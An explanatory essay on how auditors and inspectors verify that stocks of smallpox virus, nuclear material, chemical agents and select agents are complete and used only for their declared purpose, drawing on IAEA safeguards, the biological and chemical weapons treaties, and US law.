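# Verifying that stored dangerous materials and AI models are used only for their declared purpose

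## What a stock audit has to establish

Laboratories, companies and states deliberately keep some dangerous things, including smallpox virus for research on drugs and vaccines, plutonium for reactor fuel, exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for defence and, for safety testing, AI models without the usual safeguards. An audit of such a stock has to establish whether the holder (the laboratory, company, agency or state that keeps it) has what it claims to have, and whether it uses the stock only for the declared purpose, the reason it has given for keeping it. Nuclear inspectors and biosafety regulators developed most of the existing methods, each for their own material, and some of those methods depend on physical properties that a computer file does not have.

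Live smallpox virus is a convenient first case because the stock is small and its purpose is on public record. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Two known collections remain with WHO's approval, according to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) keeps one in Atlanta, and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre, keeps the other in the Novosibirsk region. VECTOR told a WHO committee in November 2021 that it had 120 strains. CDC reported 360 distinct isolates (separately recovered samples of the virus) and said earlier projects had used up another 70 or so. It also listed 28 uses of live virus, 25 in work on antibody treatments and three in work on diagnostic tests. The laboratories supplied these figures themselves, and WHO (2022) published them in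 its report of the meeting.

What would an outsider need to see before believing that this virus serves research and nothing else? A look inside the freezers is the obvious request, and if 360 isolates sit in the right places, the outsider can be fairly sure that nobody has walked off with a vial. But the list of 360 came from CDC, and inspecting the freezers on a list gives no information about a freezer that is not on it. Nor do the racks show what happened in the laboratory on the 28 occasions when staff worked with live virus. For that the outsider would want the approved project plans, the logbooks, and preferably some evidence that the scientists did not write themselves. Even a satisfied outsider might then ask why anyone still needs the virus. An audit therefore has four questions to answer:

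1. Has the holder declared everything it has?
2. Is everything it has declared still there?
3. Has the holder used the stock only as stated?
4. Does the stated purpose still justify keeping it?

Auditors rarely judge whether the benefits of a stock's purpose still justify the risks of keeping it. For smallpox, governments make that judgement. In 1999 the World Health Assembly allowed the two laboratories to keep the virus until 2002 at the latest, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2001). WHO's member states then authorised further "temporary" retention with no end date, on the understanding that the research would be time-limited and periodically reviewed. By 2012 critics thought the purpose was running out. The People's Health Movement's *Statement on Agenda Item 10.2 (D)* argued that a major review in 2011 had in effect found the research programme close to its end, while the trend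 in approved projects pointed the other way. In 2023, however, WHO's advisory committee concluded that live virus remained essential for work on diagnostics, vaccines and antiviral drugs, according to the National Academies. The Assembly endorsed retention again in 2024 and plans its next review for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

An auditor cannot settle that dispute but can report whether the tasks named in the declared purpose are nearing completion. Sequencing (reading out the genome of each isolate) is easy to track. In 2021, 88 isolates at VECTOR and 15 at CDC had not yet been sequenced. Once they all have been, sequencing will largely cease to be a reason to keep the virus.

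### Correctness and completeness

The standard terms for checking a declaration, correctness and completeness, come from nuclear safeguards. These are the technical checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies to civil nuclear material to verify that states keep their commitments about peaceful use. Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which covers all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Under such an agreement, the agency has to verify that what a state declares is both correct and complete (IAEA, 2013).

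A declaration is correct if each container it lists exists, is where the holder says it is, and holds the stated contents. It is complete if it lists everything it should. A declaration can be one without the other. For example, a laboratory that owns 360 isolates makes a correct but incomplete declaration if it accurately declares only 300 of them, and a complete but incorrect one if it declares all 360 but misstates the contents of 20.

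An auditor checks a list for correctness by looking for each item on it, and is finished once every item has been checked. Checking for completeness is harder because the auditor has to look for undeclared items everywhere else, and that search can never be finished. The IAEA had concentrated on declared material at declared facilities for two decades when, in 1991, it uncovered a hidden nuclear programme in Iraq that its routine checks had missed. In 1993, according to its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022), the agency began a programme to strengthen its checks on completeness. This led in 1997 to a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states give inspectors more information and wider access.

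The IAEA now reports its findings on declared and undeclared material separately. In 2024, 137 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For another 61 it could say this only of the declared material, because it was still evaluating whether any undeclared material existed. The unfinished evaluations don't imply that these states are hiding anything, but they do mean the agency could not yet confirm that the declarations were complete. According to an article in the IAEA's own Bulletin, the agency cannot effectively check whether a state has declared everything unless that state cooperates closely, and a state with something to hide is the least likely to do so.

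In 2014, staff preparing to move a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory off the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus in Maryland found 16 vials from the 1950s, some labelled "variola", the name of the smallpox virus. The Scientist's *Smallpox Vials Found in FDA Storage* reported the find. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists 2012 visits to both authorised repositories, in Atlanta and Novosibirsk. Those inspections could not have found the Maryland vials, however exact they were, because they covered only the two repositories.

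An auditor who opens and tests every declared container, and finds that each one matches its record, has established that the declared stock is all there. She still doesn't know whether the declaration was complete, and she has learned little about how the stock is used. In an example from the IAEA's glossary, an operator puts undeclared uranium in a safeguarded reactor, leaves it there long enough for some of it to turn into plutonium, and takes it out again. The declared fuel need never leave the building, so counts of that fuel before and after would both match the records.

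Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA defines diversion as the removal of nuclear material from peaceful activities for weapons "or for purposes unknown", so an inspector who finds that material has left peaceful use does not have to prove what the state wanted it for. This definition does not help with misuse that leaves the declared stock in place.

Real counts are also imperfect because labels can be wrong. In November 2021 a worker clearing out a freezer in a Pennsylvania laboratory found vials labelled "smallpox". SciTechDaily (2021) reported that CDC tested them and found vaccinia, the much milder virus used in the vaccine. That mistake was harmless, but a vial of vaccinia left in place of a stolen vial of variola, the smallpox virus, would also pass any inspection that checked only the label. The IAEA lists the same kind of substitution, with dummy fuel assemblies replacing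 real ones, among known concealment methods.

### Bulk material, living organisms and files

The reliability of a count depends heavily on what the auditor is counting. Plutonium in solution is bulk material, with no separate items to count, so the operator weighs it, takes samples, analyses them and calculates a total. Every figure has some error. However, the amount of plutonium changes in predictable ways. It decays at a known rate, reactors produce it in amounts that the operator can calculate, and the accounts record both. A shortfall therefore needs an explanation, whether measurement error, an unrecorded loss or a removal. The difference between the recorded and the measured stock is called material unaccounted for.

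Measurement error limits what a count of bulk material can reveal. The IAEA's glossary gives the uncertainty to expect when an operator compares the books with the measured stock, expressed as a standard deviation relative to the amount of material. It is 0.2 per cent for a uranium enrichment plant, 1 per cent for a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, and 25 per cent for a separate waste store. The agency also sets a "significant quantity" for each material, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out the making of one explosive device. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. At a plant that handled 800 kilograms of plutonium between two counts, a 1 per cent error would also be 8 kilograms. Measurement error alone could make an honest operator's stock appear short by that much, so a dishonest operator could try to hide a removal within the same margin. At a plant handling 20 kilograms,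 a 1 per cent error would be only 200 grams, so the count would be strong evidence of whether a significant quantity was missing.

Virus stocks are easier to count because each vial is an item, a unit that an auditor can identify, and the total carries no measurement error. But the number of vials is a poor guide to the quantity of virus, because the contents can multiply. Growing virus is a normal part of the research. In 2021, for example, CDC planned to grow any newly sequenced isolate that had an untested variant of the protein that the antiviral drug tecovirimat targets, to test the drug on it. Someone could also take a trace from a vial and put the vial back without changing the count. A missing vial is still alarming, but a full rack is good evidence only that no one has stolen a container, and much weaker evidence that no one has grown the virus somewhere else.

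A count of what is in storage establishes much less for digital files than for physical materials. If all the plutonium an operator ever received is in the store, none of it can be somewhere else. But anyone who can read a file can usually copy it and leave the original unchanged. An auditor can confirm that a stored exploit is present and unaltered with far more precision than any laboratory can measure plutonium, but still not know how many other copies exist. The same is true of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. So the auditor has to examine who had access to the file, where it could have gone and what anyone ran it on.

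Smallpox virus is becoming a mixed case, held as data as well as physical samples. Each isolate that CDC or VECTOR sequences exists as a file as well as a vial. At its 2021 meeting, WHO's committee noted that a laboratory in one country had rebuilt SARS-CoV-2, the virus behind COVID-19, from its genome sequence before anyone had reported a case there. The committee said this could help laboratories develop diagnostic tests quickly, but also saw a risk. An exact count of what is in the freezers now covers less of what an outsider would want to know about smallpox than it did in 1999, when the first retention decision came up.

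### Who does the checking

The holder, a national regulator or inspectors from an international body can audit the stock. Auditors further removed from the holder are generally more independent but have less access.

The people who work with a stock know it best, and outside auditors rely heavily on their records. At CDC, these records are kept in an electronic inventory with an automated audit trail, which WHO (2018) called a best practice. A holder may lie in a self-audit, but may also miss material that nobody thought to count. This happened with the vials found in Maryland, which nobody had concealed. A panel appointed by NIH later concluded that neither NIH nor the FDA had made any one person fully responsible for the storage space and its contents. The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* reported that there was no inventory policy for abandoned samples before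 2014.

A national regulator adds legal force. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) registers and inspects laboratories that hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins that nobody may possess there without registration. CDC runs it with APHIS, the Department of Agriculture's inspection service. In 2025 the programme issued 164 final inspection reports and two observations that called for immediate action, according to APHIS's *Publication of the 2025 FSAP Inspection Report Processing Annual Summary*. Such a regulator can visit often and demand records, but it belongs to the same government as some of the holders. CDC, for example, keeps one of the two smallpox collections and helps regulate such collections. That overlap does not prove that inspectors are lenient with CDC, but a sceptic in Moscow would have little reason to trust the result. A regulator also depends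 on its government for money, and a 43-day funding lapse in autumn 2025 limited the programme's work.

International inspectors answer to many governments and enter on terms that the inspected state has accepted. Besides the IAEA, the main standing inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997. Its inspectors watched states destroy their declared chemical weapons, and they visit chemical plants and the few facilities that are allowed to make small amounts of warfare agents for research, medical or protective purposes. WHO is a health agency, but it also sends experts to inspect the two smallpox repositories every two years. Their mandate covers biosafety and biosecurity at those sites but does not include searching for virus elsewhere.

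Independence is also a matter of degree at this level. CDC's Hutson notes in *Report on work with live variola virus* that WHO's advisory committee votes every year on all work with live smallpox virus. The two laboratories that do this work each have a permanent representative to the committee. Their expertise is hard to replace because nobody else has current experience with the live virus, but they also have an obvious interest in the outcome when the committee considers whether to keep the virus.

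In nuclear accounting, the plant operator, the national or regional authority and the IAEA each test whether the material unaccounted for exceeds the expected measurement error. Because all three could be working from the same false figures, IAEA inspectors also check the operator's measuring system and take their own samples for analysis.

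## Stating a purpose that an auditor can test

An auditor of a dangerous stock needs a declared purpose precise enough to compare with what is in the building. For most biological and chemical agents, purpose also decides whether the stock is legal. A laboratory may lawfully grow a strain of anthrax bacteria to develop a vaccine, but growing the same strain to release it is a crime. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, governments do not have to list every dangerous agent, and even pathogens that nobody has made yet are covered. But an auditor cannot weigh or count a purpose, so the holder has to state it in terms the auditor can check.

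### Purpose in the rules on biological weapons

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars member states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes. Making vaccines is a prophylactic purpose, and testing masks and detectors is a protective one. Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, with no exception for peaceful use.

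Article I lists no agents and gives no quantities. The convention has no inspectorate, so a state does not have to justify its holdings to anyone. Member states exchange voluntary reports on how they carry out the treaty, but Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, calls the convention essentially a gentleman's agreement.

The United States turned the treaty into criminal law in 1990. The original offence, in section 175(a) of the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, is holding an agent "for use as a weapon", which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. In October 2001 Congress added section 175(b), which sets a sentence of up to ten years for knowingly holding an agent, toxin or delivery system "of a type or in a quantity" that is not "reasonably justified" under the circumstances. Only a peaceful purpose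 can justify it, such as preventing disease, protection or "bona fide research". A prosecutor using section 175(b) doesn't have to prove any plan for a weapon. Each of the rule's four parts gives an auditor something different to check.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2004), the legal definition of a biological agent covers any microorganism that can cause disease in a living thing, spoil food or water, damage equipment or harm the environment. Many ordinary laboratories hold something that fits this definition, so a declared purpose needs to explain why a laboratory keeps a particular strain. A team developing a vaccine has an obvious reason to keep the strain that the vaccine targets, but it would need a further reason to keep a version altered to resist the vaccine.

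The word "or" makes an unacceptable amount an offence even if the strain is acceptable. The law gives no number, so an auditor has to compare the amount held with the amount the work would use up. A laboratory that needs a few millilitres of culture to check a diagnostic test would struggle to justify holding a hundred litres.

The circumstances of possession matter because vials that are lawful in a registered laboratory can be suspicious in a rented storage unit. The statute doesn't list the relevant circumstances, but the natural ones are who holds the agent, where, with what equipment and under whose approval. Circumstances are probably the most useful part of the rule for an auditor, because staffing, purchases and approvals all leave records.

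On an ordinary reading, reasonable justification requires a purpose that would explain the stock to a reasonable outsider, so the holder's own belief in the project is not enough. The words "bona fide" mean that calling the work "research" is not sufficient either. Agents still in their natural environment are exempt, so a farmer with anthrax spores in the soil commits no offence.

To convict under section 175(a), a prosecutor has to prove what the holder wanted the agent for, while section 175(b) only requires showing that no peaceful purpose reasonably explains the stock. If the holder has named a purpose in advance, an auditor can investigate a mismatch between that purpose and the stock without having to determine the holder's intent.

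Congress has also made some kinds of possession a crime regardless of purpose. Under other sections of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, someone who knowingly holds a select agent without the required registration faces up to five years in prison. Nobody may possess smallpox virus except by or under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the minimum sentence is 25 years. An investigator only has to identify the virus and check for the authorisation. Such rules are much easier to enforce, but they leave the question of purpose to the official who decides whether to register or authorise the holder.

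### Ceilings on chemical agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention starts from the same rule and adds limits on quantity. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless the holder intends it for a purpose that the treaty does not prohibit and holds it in types and quantities consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, and law enforcement, including riot control. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals, such as some rocket fuels, if they do not use the toxicity as a method of warfare. The Congressional Research Service explains that US criminal law also treats a toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose.

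Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin, VX and the mustard agents. A state may hold these only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in amounts it can justify for those purposes. It may never hold more than one tonne of them in total or acquire more than one tonne in any year. A state that holds 900 kilograms of sarin but has no project that needs it is in breach, even though it is under the one-tonne limit.

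The treaty also limits each facility. A state may have one "single small-scale facility" for its main production. Its reaction vessels may hold no more than 100 litres each and 500 litres in total, and they may not be set up to run continuously. One other site may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Sites approved for research, medical or pharmaceutical work may also make up to 10 kilograms a year each, and laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for such work need not declare it. The limit on vessel size restricts how quickly a state could build up a stock if it decided to break the treaty.

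States declare the work at these facilities both before and after it happens. At least 90 days before each year begins, the state submits the planned activities and expected production. Within 90 days after the year ends, it reports what each facility made and used. For the small-scale facility, that report includes the purpose for which it used each chemical and the most it stored at any time. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons then visit to check the figures.

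A ceiling on quantity lets inspectors report some breaches without judging motive. If the ceiling is one tonne, for example, holding 1,200 kilograms is a breach. One tonne is well above any likely protective need, since testing masks and antidotes takes kilograms or less. It is also well below the stocks that armies built for war. The United States and Russia each declared tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons.

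The ceiling doesn't help inspectors judge a stock that falls below it. In 1995 members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway with a few litres of sarin, so a stock far too small for an army can still be enough for a deadly attack. A ceiling also works only on stocks that inspectors know about, and Syria's declaration to the same inspectorate turned out to be incomplete. The list of chemicals can also be out of date. States agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after an attacker used one in the English city of Salisbury. The purpose rule already covered those agents, which is a good reason to keep it as the basis for the numerical limits.

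A ceiling on the stock would be a much weaker safeguard for pathogens than for chemical agents. A state can grow more anthrax from a sample, whereas making more sarin requires other chemicals and a plant, which inspectors can look for. A useful limit for pathogens would have to cover the capacity to grow them, which many breweries and vaccine factories have for legitimate reasons.

### Why intent is hard to see in the stock

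Defence is the most awkward purpose to audit, because defenders and attackers can need the same agent. A team testing a vaccine may have to expose vaccinated animals to the live pathogen, through the air if it expects an airborne attack. Some of the results would also interest an attacker. As Fluegel notes, the equipment and processes for making a treatment can also turn a pathogen into a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell the two kinds of work apart.

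The ambiguity is also a problem for honest holders. In September 2026 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that some states were conducting military-biological activity abroad under the pretext of cooperation for preventive or other peaceful purposes, and that this raised serious questions (Interfax, *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*). Fluegel describes years of Russian disinformation about US–Ukrainian laboratories. A government that has declared only "defensive research" has little to offer in reply to such a charge, true or false, because an offensive programme could use the same words.

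### Can anyone verify the biological convention?

Member states have argued for decades over whether outsiders can check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. In the 1990s they began to negotiate a legally binding protocol built on declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. Its supporters hoped it would make any government considering a secret programme less confident of hiding it. By July 2001, after six and a half years of talks, the chair had produced a 218-page compromise text. According to *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001), more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had backed the text as the basis for agreement. On 25 July the United States rejected it and said that no amendment could make it work.

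Ambassador Donald Mahley gave the reasons in a speech reproduced in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). One objection was that nobody could reliably list the sites relevant to the convention. The United States alone might have thousands or even tens of thousands, and their number and locations kept changing. He argued that chemical weapons were different because their ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, so an undeclared plant of that sort would itself be suspicious. But almost any biological facility of some size could be diverted to weapons work, so finding an undeclared one would mean very little.

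Mahley thought the protocol would therefore produce an almost random list of sites, and that inspectors would visit a random sample of that list. He expected most visits to take place in the countries least likely to have a weapons programme. He also thought detailed declarations could expose secrets of the US biodefence programme, the largest that any participant had described, and that visitors could infer commercial secrets even from a factory's capacity. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have given useful, accurate or complete information.

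Pearson and colleagues replied that the US arguments were illogical and that several of the concerns had no basis in the protocol's text. They saw the protocol as one strand in a "web of deterrence", along with controls on pathogens, protective measures and a firm international response to any breach, and did not expect it to stop a determined state on its own. They also pointed out that the United States had submitted only 16 of the more than 450 working papers in the talks. The protocol had American defenders too. One of them, Leonard, acknowledged the text's flaws at a congressional hearing two weeks before the rejection but said that completing it would improve US security. Mahley testified for the government at the same hearing (*The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001).

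The two sides were partly measuring the protocol against different standards. Mahley's argument about the number of sites is strong, but it concerns completeness and doesn't show that checks on a declared project are useless. He made that claim separately, saying that a visit to a guilty site would have almost no chance of finding anything. How true this is depends on what the site has declared. A visitor can hardly find anything that contradicts "biodefence research", but might well find something that contradicts a statement of which strain the laboratory holds, how much of it, and which experiments it is for.

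The talks collapsed, and verification stayed off the agenda for two decades. In 2022 member states set up a working group to develop measures to strengthen the convention, "including possible legally-binding measures" (decision quoted in BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). Compliance and verification is one of its seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any delegation can block the result. The group did not finish its work in December 2025 and made modest progress in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

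On 23 September 2025, before the December session, President Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel thought the offer was valuable mainly as a political opening, because the US government had long resisted such proposals, and reported that no experts expected AI to solve the verification problem alone.

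The United States gave little further detail about the proposal. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (The Trench, 2026) describes a side event that US officials held in Geneva on 15 December. The officials suggested that AI could help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The main speaker mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of the speech and did not link it to AI, and the United States submitted no working paper on the proposal. Some of these tools might help with completeness, since software can search far more publications and trade records than a team of inspectors can. None of them would show why a laboratory holds a particular strain, though they might turn up a purchase or a paper that doesn't fit the stated reason.

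According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the US delegation was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding" at the working group's session in August 2026. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft in earlier sessions. But in the September message that criticised work abroad, Lavrov also called for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. Export controls, already disputed in 2001, remained deeply contested, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

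By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or informally. The figure overstates how close they are to success, because no state is bound by any paragraph until all of them accept the whole. Even a complete agreement would not create inspections. The draft would set up another group to discuss verification. In a United Nations transcript, a facilitator proposes that this group discuss prohibited activities, agents and toxins "including quantities", and equipment and means of delivery. These subjects follow Article I closely, so the discussion would begin from the same undefined quantities as in 1972. The working group's last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, and a conference of all member states will consider the results in 2027.

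### Turning "defensive research" into a declaration

A national regulator can require a testable statement of purpose, and a laboratory that wants to be believed can offer one, without waiting for treaty negotiations in Geneva. Suppose a laboratory declares that its strain of anthrax is "retained for defensive research". An auditor can hardly test that statement, because any count, logbook or experiment would be consistent with it, short of open preparation for an attack.

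Suppose the actual work is to find out whether a stored antibody treatment for anthrax loses strength over three years. The staff plan one test a month, each using one vial of bacteria, so they need 36 vials. With four spares, the laboratory can justify 40. The rest of the declaration follows from the same plan, as in this invented example.

| Element | What the laboratory declares | What would contradict it |
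|---|---|---|
| Project | Monthly tests of one antibody treatment, January 2027 to December 2029 | No test results, or no stock of the treatment |
| Amount | 40 vials of one named strain; never more than 200 millilitres of live culture | A different strain, unexplained vials, or purchases of growth medium far beyond the tests' needs |
| People | Six named staff, always working in pairs | Entry logs that show anyone else, or one person alone |
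| Place | One freezer and one laboratory room | Traces of the strain in another room |
| Permitted activities | Thaw, grow, test against the treatment, confirm identity, destroy | Genetic changes to the strain, equipment for aerosol work, or a shipment to another laboratory |
| End date | 31 December 2029, then destruction or a new declaration | Vials still in the freezer in January 2030 with no new declaration |

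The elements correspond to the parts of section 175(b). The named strain is the type, the 40 vials are the quantity, and the people, place and permitted activities are the circumstances. The project, with its end date, is the justification. The last column matters most because an entry is too vague to test if the laboratory cannot think of any evidence that would contradict it.

After one year, the auditor should find 12 test reports and 28 vials. If she finds 12 reports but only 20 vials, the four spares could account for half of the shortfall, and the laboratory has to explain the other four vials. If she finds all 40 vials and no reports, nothing is missing, but the project has not started and the reason for keeping the strain is in doubt. If she finds all 40 vials and 12 reports, the staff have probably been growing fresh bacteria to replace what they used. That may be innocent, but it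 is outside the plan, and the culture records should show the new growth.

The laboratory has to lodge the declaration with someone else before the work begins. Otherwise it could wait for the audit and write a purpose to fit whatever it has stored. The Chemical Weapons Convention's advance reports do this for Schedule 1 chemicals, and for smallpox a WHO committee considers each project before it starts. Research plans change, so the laboratory also needs a quick way to amend its declaration, with the old version kept on file. A declaration that is too narrow will produce frequent trivial breaches, such as someone filling in for a sick colleague, and auditors may then stop taking breaches seriously. Amendments also carry a risk, because a series of small changes, each reasonable by itself, can together turn a storage test into a different project.

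Even full compliance with this declaration would not prove good intentions. Staff could follow every line and still learn something useful to an attacker, and their government might have wanted the results for that reason. The declaration only limits what staff can do with the strain without being noticed.

Mahley's worry about secrecy also applies here. An enemy could learn from a declaration this specific which strain the defenders are concerned about and which treatment they are relying on. The defenders could give the full declaration to a national regulator and give foreign governments a version that omits the strain and the treatment. But a foreign government would then have to trust the regulator on the points it most wanted to check.

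## Exemptions for small amounts and approved uses

Every regime exempts small amounts or approved uses from some or all of its checks. One reason is cost, since a regulator would soon run out of staff if it required a declaration as detailed as the anthrax example for every gram of uranium and every blood sample. Another is medicine, since a hospital has to be able to test a patient for plague without first registering as a plague laboratory. Some materials also pose little risk, and some governments will not let inspectors near their warships. Export rules for hacking tools and the EU's AI Act contain exemptions too.

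A rule can exempt a quantity, such as one kilogram of plutonium; a use, such as uranium inside a measuring instrument; or a form of the material, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to cause serious disease. Nuclear safeguards also let a state withdraw any amount of submarine fuel from normal inspection. Withdrawal carries the most risk because a state could withdraw enough material for many bombs.

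### Nuclear material: grams, kilograms and tonnes

The nuclear rules come from the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements. Paragraph 36 exempts material according to its use. It covers plutonium and enriched uranium used in instruments in gram quantities or less, such as the thin uranium coating in some neutron detectors. It also covers material in non-nuclear products such as alloys and ceramics, if the material can still be recovered. If recovery is not practicable, the agency can end safeguards on the material permanently. The paragraph also exempts plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238, an isotope that powers some spacecraft and gives off too much heat for a practical weapon.

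Paragraph 37 exempts material by quantity, whatever its use. At any one time a state may have exemptions for up to 10 tonnes of natural and slightly depleted uranium, 20 tonnes of more depleted uranium, 20 tonnes of thorium, and one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. Plutonium counts towards that kilogram at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts at its weight times its enrichment, so 5 kilograms at 20 per cent uses up the whole allowance. Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent counts at its weight times five times the square of its enrichment, so a state could exempt 80 kilograms at 5 per cent.

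The exemption limit for plutonium is one kilogram, an eighth of a significant quantity. The limit for natural uranium is looser, at 10 tonnes, which is a full significant quantity. But natural uranium can't be made into bomb material without an enrichment plant or a reactor, and inspectors have a chance of finding either.

The agency has little discretion over these requests. Under the model agreement, it "shall" exempt material that fits the rule if a state asks, so an official who doubts the stated purpose has no obvious ground for refusal.

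Exempt material has to come back under safeguards before anyone processes it or stores it with safeguarded material. Otherwise, a plant that was short of safeguarded uranium could make up the difference with exempt uranium stored nearby. According to the IAEA, states with an Additional Protocol also have to report the quantities, uses and locations of most exempt material. The material still remains exempt from routine inspection.

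The IAEA learned the value of that record from a broader concession called the small quantities protocol. From 1974, states with less nuclear material than the paragraph 37 limits, and none in a nuclear facility, could suspend most safeguards procedures. They didn't have to submit an initial list of their material or admit inspectors, so the agency had no good way to check that they still qualified. In 2005 its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees it, called this a weakness. The revised protocol requires the initial list, allows inspections, and is not available to a state that has decided to build a nuclear facility. Saudi Arabia kept the old version until the end of 2024, while building its first research reactor.

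### Submarine fuel

Paragraph 14 of the model agreement lets a state without nuclear weapons remove material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, which in practice means submarine fuel. It sets no limit on the amount. By outside estimates, a submarine reactor of the kind Australia plans to acquire holds hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, while the significant quantity for such uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

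The state first informs the IAEA of the activity. It must make clear that the use does not break any earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that it will not make weapons from the material while safeguards do not apply. The state and the agency then agree on an arrangement that identifies, "to the extent possible", the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of its unsafeguarded material. Safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity. The agency has no power to approve or reject the military use, and its agreement may not involve classified knowledge of that use.

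No country had concluded such an arrangement by November 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Australia, Brazil and South Korea were all in talks. Australia is to get its submarines through AUKUS, a 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin discussions, according to the agency's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2023). Brazil's safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, has its own version of the rule, which uses the term "special procedures". According to a working paper published by the United Nations, continued visits by inspectors to the Brazilian programme will help work out the details.

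South Korea gave formal notice in September 2026 and held its first technical consultation with the agency on 8 October. It plans to make its own fuel from imported uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent, and to launch the first submarine in the mid-2030s.

Governments disagree over who should decide how the agency monitors submarine fuel. China's ambassador told the Board in November 2026 that the Board and all member states should settle the arrangements for South Korea, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The United States replied that the agency already has the authority to negotiate. The three AUKUS governments said in a September statement on Australia's programme that the finished arrangement would go to the Board "for appropriate action" (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS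 partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). That phrase leaves open whether the Board would vote on the arrangement or only take note of it.

The AUKUS governments have a good legal case because, as they say, the drafters of the safeguards system foresaw naval reactors and wrote a provision for them. They also say Australia's arrangement will let the agency keep meeting its technical objectives, but nobody outside the talks can test that claim until there is a text to read.

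A submarine on patrol takes its fuel out of inspectors' sight for long periods, as the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in The Korea Herald's *Seoul, IAEA begin expert talks on nuclear submarine safeguards*. An arrangement could let inspectors measure the fuel before workers seal it in the reactor and again when it comes out, perhaps 30 years later. In between, the best evidence that the fuel is still in place might be that the submarine still sails under nuclear power, since it must have most of its fuel on board to do so. That reasoning doesn't work for spare fuel on land or for a boat that spends years in dock.

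### Nerve agents, weakened strains and patient specimens

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals in total each year are exempt from both declaration and international inspection. The exemption does not cover protective work, such as testing gas masks against sarin. The treaty's purpose rule still applies to any amount, and the state must still count the chemicals towards its one-tonne ceiling. Without international inspection, national rules determine whether anyone outside the laboratory sees its records.

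US rules for select agents grant exemptions based on form, amount and time. A laboratory can ask the Federal Select Agent Program to exclude a weakened strain or a modified toxin. According to the programme's *Guidance on the Inventory of Select Agents and Toxins*, the laboratory must document that the strain or toxin no longer poses a severe threat to public, animal or plant health. Once the programme agrees, holders don't have to keep inventory records for the excluded material. Excluded strains include the Sterne strain of anthrax bacteria, which vets use as a livestock vaccine.

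Dead bacteria and inactive toxins need no application because the rules do not cover them. The laboratory must still keep evidence on file that its method of killing or inactivating them works. This matters because such methods can fail. In 2015 the US military found that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had spent years sending out supposedly dead anthrax spores, some of which were still alive.

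Small amounts of working toxin are exempt too. The limit is 1,000 milligrams for ricin, for example, and 1 milligram for botulinum toxin. The limits apply to each principal investigator (the scientist in charge of a project), and the supplier must document that the recipient has a legitimate need for the toxin.

Hospitals get an exemption for specimens from a patient infected with a select agent, but they must transfer or destroy the specimens within seven calendar days of the end of the patient's care. A diagnostic laboratory that identifies a select agent must also report it, so the authorities know the specimen existed even if the hospital has since destroyed it.

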